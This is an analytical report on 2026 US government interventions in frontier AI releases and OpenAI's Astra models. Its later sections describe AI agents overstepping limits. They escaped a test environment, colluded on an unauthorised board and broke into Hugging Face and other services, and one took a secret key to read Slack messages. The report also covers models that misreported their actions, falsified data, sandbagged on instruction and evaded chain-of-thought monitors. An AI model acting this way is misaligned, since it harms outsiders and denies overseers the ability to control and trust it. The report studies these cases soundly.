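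Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests a more promising argument, that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to build hacking tools. But this would justify controlling only the dangerous answers. To defend a ban on every answer to every foreigner, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. The order's worldwide scope is another difficulty. The regulation concerns military intelligence in certain countries, but the order also applied to a Canadian lawyer drafting a contract.

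Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's powers. Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. Four members of the House, two from each party, had already sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, and who could restore access and by what criteria. They also asked whether he had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires before the government controls an emerging technology. Kessler later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and that orders issued by letter did not require their review.

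The department withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which made it less likely that a court would decide whether access is an export. The government can therefore use the same argument again, and other developers have to plan for that. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that individual enforcement decisions can together create a rule that nobody has debated. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order lacked the transparent legal process such a power needs.

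One person familiar with the events called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". The June executive order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, and companies can still legally release a model without showing it to the government first. But according to S&P Global, Kessler warned in July that BIS could restrict the models of developers who bypassed the voluntary process.

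## GPT-5.6 in June and July 2026: a preview limited at the US government's request

While Fable 5 was still offline, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved organisations. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed. It began a limited preview on 26 June and released the model to the public on 9 July.

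OpenAI received a request, whereas Anthropic received an export control order. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on 2 June, describes the review of new models as voluntary, and agencies were still working out its details. People disagree about whether OpenAI could really have refused.

### What the executive order provides for

Much of the order is about defending computer systems. For example, it tells agencies to set up a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The part on new models is short. It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. In the published text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence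 Innovation and Security*, the review works like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides whether the model's cyber abilities pass a classified threshold.
3. If they do, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
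4. The developer and the government select those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so a developer that followed every step could wait much longer than a month before a public launch. The order also sets no pass mark and gives the government no formal power to object to a release, whatever the tests find. The threshold is limited to cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

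The order explicitly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the president could not have created one by order anyway without a new law from Congress or an existing one to rely on. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that regulators in a mandatory system would first need a way to measure which models are dangerous, and that the classified test could give them one.

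An earlier draft gave the government 90 days of access, according to the lobbying firm BGR, and some people in the industry wanted 14. Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. The signed version shortened the access period and added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for the industry. He thought the two versions were otherwise much the same, and that companies still had reason to fear a voluntary system would become mandatory.

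### The testing agreements

The government already had a way to test models before release. On 5 May, CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed similar agreements in August 2024, and that CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

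Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that CAISI can examine these companies' models before and after release, and that the developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Testing models with and without safeguards is valuable because the version without them shows what a successful jailbreak could expose, and the version with them shows how hard the jailbreak is. The two sides in the dispute over Fable 5 had argued about both questions without publishing figures for either.

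CAISI's operating budget is $15 million a year, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million to carry out its tasks under Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The executive order doesn't name CAISI and has the NSA decide which models are covered.

### From a planned open launch to about 20 organisations

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, which is cheaper; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI had planned to offer them to everyone at once. Announcing the preview on X, Altman called it "bad news" and said it replaced "the open access launch we were planning on", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

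The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. On 24 June Altman told his staff about the limited release and spoke with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, relaying a report by The Information, gives a stronger account, in which Lutnick phoned to warn OpenAI against going ahead until more agencies had signed off.

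OpenAI's own tests partly support the comparison with Mythos. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, while producing about a third as much text. However, when OpenAI tested Sol on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and pieces of exploits but never assembled a complete working attack. OpenAI therefore rated Sol "High" for cyber risk, one level below "Critical". The government has not published its own measurement, and its classified test was not due until August.

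Accounts differ on how the first users were chosen. According to The Decoder, Altman told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". OpenAI's public statement was milder, describing partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that customers needed government clearance, but also that OpenAI described sharing names with the government and receiving feedback. These accounts could all be accurate if OpenAI left out anyone the government objected to. One would need to know whether OpenAI ever admitted a customer against the government's wishes to tell whether the government was giving feedback or approval.

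The preview began with 20 partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack. They used the models through OpenAI's API and its programming tool Codex, but not through ChatGPT. OpenAI expected to add more partners the following week. By 8 July, OpenAI was expanding the preview to other countries, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*.

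Because the framework did not exist yet, officials and OpenAI improvised most of the steps.

| Step | Under the executive order | With GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which models need review | The NSA director applies a classified cyber test | Officials reportedly judged the model "Mythos-like" |
| Starting the review | The developer approaches the government | OpenAI showed officials the model, and two White House offices asked for a limited launch |
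| Testing | The government has up to 30 days before partners get the model | CAISI did further testing while partners were already using it |
| Choosing partners | The developer and the government select them together | OpenAI sent names, and the government commented on them or approved them |
| Opening the model to the public | No rule | OpenAI reported a "green light", which the White House denied giving |

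### What happened in the 13 days

OpenAI planned two more weeks of testing by human red-teamers during the preview. It also sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions while CAISI ran its tests, Axios reports. On the day of the public launch, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the government, but he did not describe any of them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). The press accounts of the talks also don't mention any fault that CAISI found.

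OpenAI's documents from before and after the preview offer only a few clues. In both, OpenAI rates all three models "High" for cyber and for biological and chemical risk, and reports spending more than 700,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip on automated red-teaming. It had already reported that figure on 26 June, so most of this work must have come before the preview.

The main new figure appeared on 9 July in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports that Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those of earlier models. This does not show what the preview achieved, because OpenAI compared Sol with its predecessors and not with the version that partners received in June. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 have the same gap. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI could fill it by running the same attacks and harmless requests against both the June and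 July versions.

OpenAI also wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards got in the way of harmless requests in ordinary work. At the public launch, it acknowledged that they could. Users of ChatGPT and Codex can send a blocked request to a less capable model instead, much as Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI has not published how often the safeguards mistakenly blocked its partners' requests.

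A preview of this size could reveal common faults but not rare ones. Even if each of the 20 organisations had 50 people (a hypothetical figure) using the model every day, 13 days would give only 13,000 user-days. A fault that appears once in a million user-days would almost certainly have gone unseen. The later partners made finding such a fault somewhat more likely, but all of them were organisations the government found acceptable, which were the least likely to try to misuse the model.

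The preview was also too short to give defenders much of a head start. Large companies needed three weeks or more to patch their own code with Claude Security, which is longer than the preview lasted, and open-source maintainers usually take longer still. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview had already been searching for flaws since April.

The security reason for delaying GPT-5.6 also became weaker on 1 July, when Anthropic put Fable 5 back on public sale after officials had accepted its new safeguards. Anyone could then use a Mythos-class model with safeguards. Keeping GPT-5.6 from the public for another eight days could reduce risk only if its safeguards were weaker than Fable 5's or if officials had not finished testing them. Either is possible, and unfinished testing would be a good reason to wait, but the government has given neither explanation.

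### Whether OpenAI could have refused

On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a wide release. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted," that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies," and that all testing and meetings were voluntary. But according to Smillie, OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders.

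The official was right about the law, since no statute required OpenAI to ask and the executive order disclaims any such requirement. Some evidence also suggests OpenAI cooperated willingly. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the order against Fable 5. Altman later called the process "very productive" and said government testing was good as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick".

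OpenAI was less enthusiastic when the preview began. Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", and the company wrote in its announcement that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. It accepted the limit as the surest way to a wider release within weeks. OpenAI also gave a safety reason for releasing the model in phases, which was that tests cannot capture every way people might use it. That reason is sound, but it evidently wasn't what persuaded OpenAI, since the company had planned an open launch with the same test results.

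Lutnick's part in the talks is the best evidence that OpenAI was under pressure. Two weeks before he called Altman, he had signed the order that took Fable 5 offline, and on 24 June nobody knew when it would return. OpenAI would have taken the possibility of a similar order seriously even without a threat from him.

Even a modest risk of the same treatment would have made waiting sensible. Suppose OpenAI expected a forced withdrawal to last 90 days, an invented figure. Launching immediately would then have cost it more days of sales, on average, than a 13-day wait if the chance of a withdrawal were above

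13/90 ≈ 0.14,

or about one in seven. If OpenAI had somehow known that Fable 5 would be back after 19 days, the chance would have had to be above 68%. A withdrawal also does more damage per day than a delay, because customers have already started to depend on the model.

Critics with different politics therefore describe the process as licensing. On the day the preview began, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the executive order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", citing both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing legal powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers the framework "voluntary" in name only. It accepts that presidents may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model,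 but wants Congress to set the conditions. It also worries that a president could use the informal process to favour friendly companies.

If de facto licensing means that a company needs permission in practice but not in law, the term fits GPT-5.6 fairly well. OpenAI gave up a planned launch, let the government influence who could use the model, and went ahead after hearing that officials were satisfied. The case does not show how the government would treat a company that refused. No developer of a Mythos-class model is known to have launched one over an explicit objection. The closest case is Fable 5, but Anthropic maintains that officials had not objected before its launch. In July a Commerce official made refusing look even riskier by warning that the department could restrict the models of developers who bypassed the review.

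If the White House approved nothing, as it insists, then a company that delays a launch after a request and a few phone calls has no government decision to contest. When Lutnick restricted Fable 5, he signed a letter, which a customer could challenge in court. The company can't rely on the executive order either, because it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Roytburg and Nolan report critics' concern that a system without published criteria or an appeal leaves officials free to decide which companies reach the market.

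The process was quick by Altman's standard, since 13 days is less than half the 30 that the order allows for government access alone. Outsiders cannot judge whether it was fair, because they don't know what officials asked for or whether officials would ask the same of a competitor. It was not easy to understand, because several agencies were involved and there was no written procedure. Altman expected the next review to be smoother because OpenAI had been through the process once and now understood it.

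### A framework that companies could read but not copy

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline, but would not say what was in it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, staff went through the text with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Axios later reported that attendees at an early-August meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so companies now rely largely on memory.

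Almost everything the public knows about the contents comes from people who were briefed on those meetings. Axios reports the following:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models, and states that nothing in it restricts them once their developers have released them.
- During a review of up to 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does.
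- Officials from various parts of the administration take part, and no single office runs the review.

This definition of a covered model seems vaguer than the one in the executive order, because "national security risks" could mean many things, whereas the order refers only to cyber abilities, which the NSA can test. One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean". The definition also seems narrower, because the order does not distinguish between open and closed models.

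The framework excludes open models, the only ones whose release nobody can reverse. The exclusion has a practical basis, because the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", according to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The strongest open-weight developers are Chinese companies with little reason to care about that. But the government could have invited American developers of open models to submit them before publishing the weights, when a delay can still prevent harm.

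Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions of their models as close as possible to the public release. This avoids a weakness in the testing of GPT-4, in which the Alignment Research Center never examined the version that OpenAI launched. But testing a near-final version does not address harm that a model causes during development. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar break-ins by its own models, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' sources said the framework has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

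There is a reasonable case for keeping part of the system secret. If the NSA published its cyber test, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities the government considers most dangerous. The order therefore classifies the test and the threshold, but not the framework, which covers matters such as how the government stores a model and whom a developer should contact. Asked about this, the White House official said only that being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" something to everyone.

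Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Companies that were not invited to the briefings cannot tell whether their models are covered, and Semafor reports that people in the industry worry these companies may stay out of the review because they know too little about it. Invited companies can plan their launches around the rules, which gives the largest developers an advantage. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected the result to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden.

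Secrecy also makes it hard to hold the government to its own rules. If officials sent one company's model to six agencies and a rival's to two, nobody outside could tell whether the framework allowed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that favours stronger AI rules, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work "if only tech companies know what’s in" it (quoted in Fortune, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the non-profit and the Center for Democracy and Technology led more than 25 organisations from left and right in asking the White House to publish the framework.

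The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October and appears not to have done so since. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unknown on that date, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether companies may share models with foreign governments. The administration has turned instead to an accord on companies' internal controls, which six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order, towards what Trump called "self-policing". According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed at a meeting with officials on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a review by independent board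 committees by 31 January 2027.

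## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026: one model restricted, one not released

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and, within four weeks, shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI had ever placed at its highest level of cyber danger, and the company kept the model's most advanced hacking functions from most users. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because in tests the model went beyond its instructions and described its work inaccurately. OpenAI attributed both decisions to its own safety standards, whereas GPT-5.6 had been limited by a government request.

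### OpenAI's danger levels and who applies them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It is meant to prevent severe harm, by which OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each kind of ability has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, at which stricter rules apply. For cyber, they work as follows (a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about):

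| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| What OpenAI must do during development | Secure the model, and guard against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk; halt development until it has specified a Critical standard for them |
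| What OpenAI must do before release | Have strong safeguards against misuse | Have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |

Staff test a model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior employees. They also report on the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain, much as in a safety case. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or a designate, makes the final decision. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

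The group can therefore only advise OpenAI's leadership, which appoints its members for one-year terms. Under the framework, the group has no power to "filibuster", so leadership can decide without it. OpenAI also does not need approval from anyone outside the company to release a model.

If another developer releases a model at one of these levels without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can relax its own. Before doing so, it must confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stricter than the other developer's. OpenAI did not cite this exception when it announced Astra.

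### From the August warning to the September release

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It introduced stricter rules for work on Astra, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger encryption of the weights. Internal work that did not yet meet these rules had to stop, but the rest could continue.

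After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI also paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, then resumed smaller-scale work under tighter controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it kept certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. Four days later, it designated Astra Critical.

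It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule on halting development. The 2025 framework contained detailed security requirements for High but none for Critical, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. In its August and September announcements, OpenAI listed many new protections but did not set out a Critical standard or say when it adopted one. If no such standard existed by 28 August, restarting the large run is hard to reconcile with the framework. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet designated any model as Critical and that the run met new safety and security requirements. But if the rule applies only after a formal designation, OpenAI can put off a halt by delaying that designation.

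The evidence for the designation is fairly strong. OpenAI first used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra scored 100%, but may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two zero-days during the test.

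OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. In each, the model found new flaws and combined them into a working attack. The definition of Critical requires success against "many" systems, so OpenAI still had to use judgement. AISI later tested Astra on a hardened network, and the model took control in every completed run, which supports the rating.

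OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. As with GPT-4, outsiders cannot tell how much of this time was a delay. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme got the model first, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow "in the coming days".

The limits on features mattered more than this short first stage. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the released model could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security, but it blocked exploit creation. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber work. OpenAI planned to give more defenders this access through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

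Anthropic gave defenders a head start by keeping Mythos Preview from the public. OpenAI released Astra to almost everyone but reserved its most dangerous functions for defenders, so the defenders' advantage lasts only as long as the safeguards hold. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the models' own refusals, not the classifiers and monitors around Astra.

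That comparison may overstate Astra's improvement over earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from AI attackers told to get past GPT models, and that OpenAI expected earlier models to do badly on them. New attacks written against Astra would be a fairer test. OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adapt to the model's answers, and reports that Astra improved on those tests too.

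### Better behaved, but harder to monitor

A model this good at hacking could cause harm even if no user wants it to, so OpenAI also tested Astra's alignment, meaning how well it keeps to what its developer and users intend. Some of these tests were based on the Hugging Face incident. In one, OpenAI gave each model extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted a second target, outside the assigned one, that the model could attack to get the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did.

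OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past programming tasks from its own staff with each model and used an AI monitor to look for serious misbehaviour. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, although nothing in the conversation had authorised this.

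These rates are low, but they would matter at scale. If customers gave Astra 10 million similar tasks a day (an invented figure), 34 in 54,218 would mean about 6,300 serious cases a day. OpenAI warns that its staff's work differs from customers', so the rate for customers could be higher or lower. OpenAI also runs a monitor that can stop a task when it detects unauthorised activity.

But OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. The monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Astra writes less of this reasoning, has more control over what it contains, and less often reveals its own misbehaviour there. In one test, OpenAI told each model to deliberately answer questions about dangerous knowledge badly and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading only the chain of thought caught nearly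 all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but less than 11% of Astra's.

The decline in monitoring weakens part of the case for release. In the replayed programming tasks, OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, so Astra may have got fewer flags partly because its reasoning revealed less. The test with the planted target avoids this problem because it counts attacks. OpenAI argues that Astra's better behaviour justifies the release despite the weaker monitoring, and says it found signs of evasion mainly when it told the model to evade. It also promises not to accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a limit it has not specified, unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned.

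### What outside testers could establish

Several outside organisations tested Astra before its release, but they had little time. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. However, in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

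AISI's results were less favourable. It simulated a difficult hacking challenge in which the model seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra sometimes attacked open-source projects outside the challenge, for example by inventing identities to get harmful code accepted. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, but in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out.

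In late September, The Next Web reported an AISI comparison in which Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. This conflicts with OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol, which may be true on average but does not hold in every situation. Part of the difference could be skill, since a weaker model may try the same attack and fail. Astra also often suspected that the setting was simulated, and AISI did not know how much this affected the model's actions.

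Six days after releasing the model, OpenAI revised the system card to emphasise that finding no failures in a test doesn't show that a model is reliable elsewhere. This is a fair reading of its results and should have been as prominent at launch.

Anyone with access can study how the released version behaves, but outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's tests on versions without safeguards or check its internal security rules. They also have to trust OpenAI's claim that the safeguards it used for customers in July would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI has not published the tests behind it.

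### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October through ChatGPT and Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain cited how well it stayed within its authorised scope and how it told users what it had done.

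The newspaper also reported that the model showed more deception than its predecessor and sometimes misreported which actions it had taken. It carried on with tasks without asking permission and in some cases used outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. But it had also become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping early, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness".

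These changes may be connected. Rewarding a model for finishing difficult tasks teaches it to keep going when something gets in the way. The model should work around a fault in the code but respect a refusal of access. Jain told the *Journal* that this balance was hard to get right. OpenAI had not established the cause and planned to investigate it.

The reports don't say how often GPT-6.1 Astra failed or what result would have been good enough. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it had the same kind of faults, as the Slack messages show. Without figures for both models, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 was much worse or whether OpenAI had become stricter after further incidents in September. The reports also don't say who made the decision or whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it.

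The decision probably hurt OpenAI commercially. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that the decision came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a new model. But an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 and train it further to behave correctly. By December, AISI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

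### Harm that comes before a release decision

The decision whether to release a model comes too late to prevent some harms, as the break-in at Hugging Face shows. In July OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could turn known software flaws into working attacks. The agents got out of the test environment, took over accounts on outside services and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

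METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

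A staged release reduces harm by limiting how many people can use a model. No customer was involved here, and an agent that can reach the internet can harm outsiders even when its developer is the only user. Limiting the model to a preview for 20 trusted partners, or never releasing it, would not have changed what happened.

Testing can be the most dangerous stage. OpenAI tests versions that rarely refuse, with the best available tools, to learn what an attacker could get from a model. The version with the fewest safeguards may therefore be running months before the public version, so the test environment has to prevent harm.

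OpenAI's framework addresses part of this problem. Even at the High level, OpenAI must guard against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use, though the framework does not specify whether a test with 1,200 agents counts as such use. The stricter Critical rules depend on OpenAI knowing that a model is approaching that level. OpenAI reached that conclusion about Astra only after staff were already working with the model.

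After the incident, OpenAI introduced earlier checks. A new Astra model must pass alignment tests before staff can use it, and its use is then restricted for a period before it becomes more widely available inside the company. Monitors watch every use of Astra with tools, including in training, and can alert people who can stop it.

Despite these measures, there was another escape in September, when an agent in training got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools. Engadget also lists earlier break-ins at Australia's public health insurance system, a service that distributes Ruby software and a German coding forum. In more than 50 cases, OpenAI's agents had posted images from ChatGPT users on photo-sharing sites.

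Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra protected customers from its faults, but OpenAI still has the model and plans to keep training its base model. To reduce the risk from that work, OpenAI has to make similar decisions before its staff start a large training run, run a test with weakened safeguards, or give a model access to real systems. Outsiders usually learn of these decisions only if OpenAI announces them or something goes wrong.

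### What part the US government had

On 7 August OpenAI promised to work with "relevant government agencies" to test Astra. The federal framework for reviewing new models had been ready for only a few days. OpenAI released Astra 27 days later, within the framework's 30-day limit, but this does not establish that a review took place. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the safety overview mentions a US test, approval or objection.

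OpenAI also cited only its own test results as the reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. It was under political pressure at the time. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on attacks by AI agents, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who had sued OpenAI in June, was asking a state court to restrict the company until outsiders could check its models. None of the reports says that this pressure influenced the decision.

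Accounts of Uthmeier's request differ. Asianet Newsable writes that he wanted to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside checks, while Engadget writes that he wanted to stop it from training them without independent oversight. A ban on deployment would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Independent oversight of training might have helped, but only if it also covered tests like the one the agents escaped from.

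## The argument that governments should decide, and the objections to it

OpenAI judged by its own rules that GPT-6 Astra was ready for the public and that GPT-6.1 Astra was not. Many people who work on AI policy, including the head of Anthropic, think a government should have the final say in such cases. Their argument rests on five premises:

1. Releasing a powerful model puts people at risk who never agreed to it.
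2. The developer profits from the release and judges its own safety work.
3. Competitors gain whenever a developer waits.
4. Tests can estimate a risk, but how much risk to accept is a value judgement.
5. Value judgements that affect everyone belong to public bodies that answer to the people affected.

Anyone who accepts all five premises has good reason to deny companies the final decision. But a government could respond by making developers publish their test results, making them pay for harm, or taking the power to block a release. Most of the premises, on their own, support only the milder measures.

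### From Altman's testimony to Amodei's essay

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked senators to consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a certain level of ability (The Washington Times, 2023). He also proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful systems (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023).

The same year, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that governments should regulate frontier models because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and a model's abilities can spread widely. They considered self-regulation by companies an important first step, but wanted governments to set standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance, possibly through licensing.

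By May 2025 Altman's emphasis had changed. He told senators that the country should keep doing what had worked for so long, in testimony that Fortune (2025) called "worlds away" from his earlier appearance. OpenAI has since moved part of the way back towards his earlier position. According to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*, in June 2026 it called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, including "slowing frontier development when needed".

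On 10 June 2026, the day after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a much more detailed proposal. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if they are badly designed. Under his plan, a qualified outside tester would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

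Anthropic had until then mainly supported laws that require disclosure. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed the important dangers. He thinks Mythos Preview settled that question for cyber risks, and he expects biological risks to follow. Two days after he published the essay, the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline without the kind of law he was asking for.

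### What the premises justify

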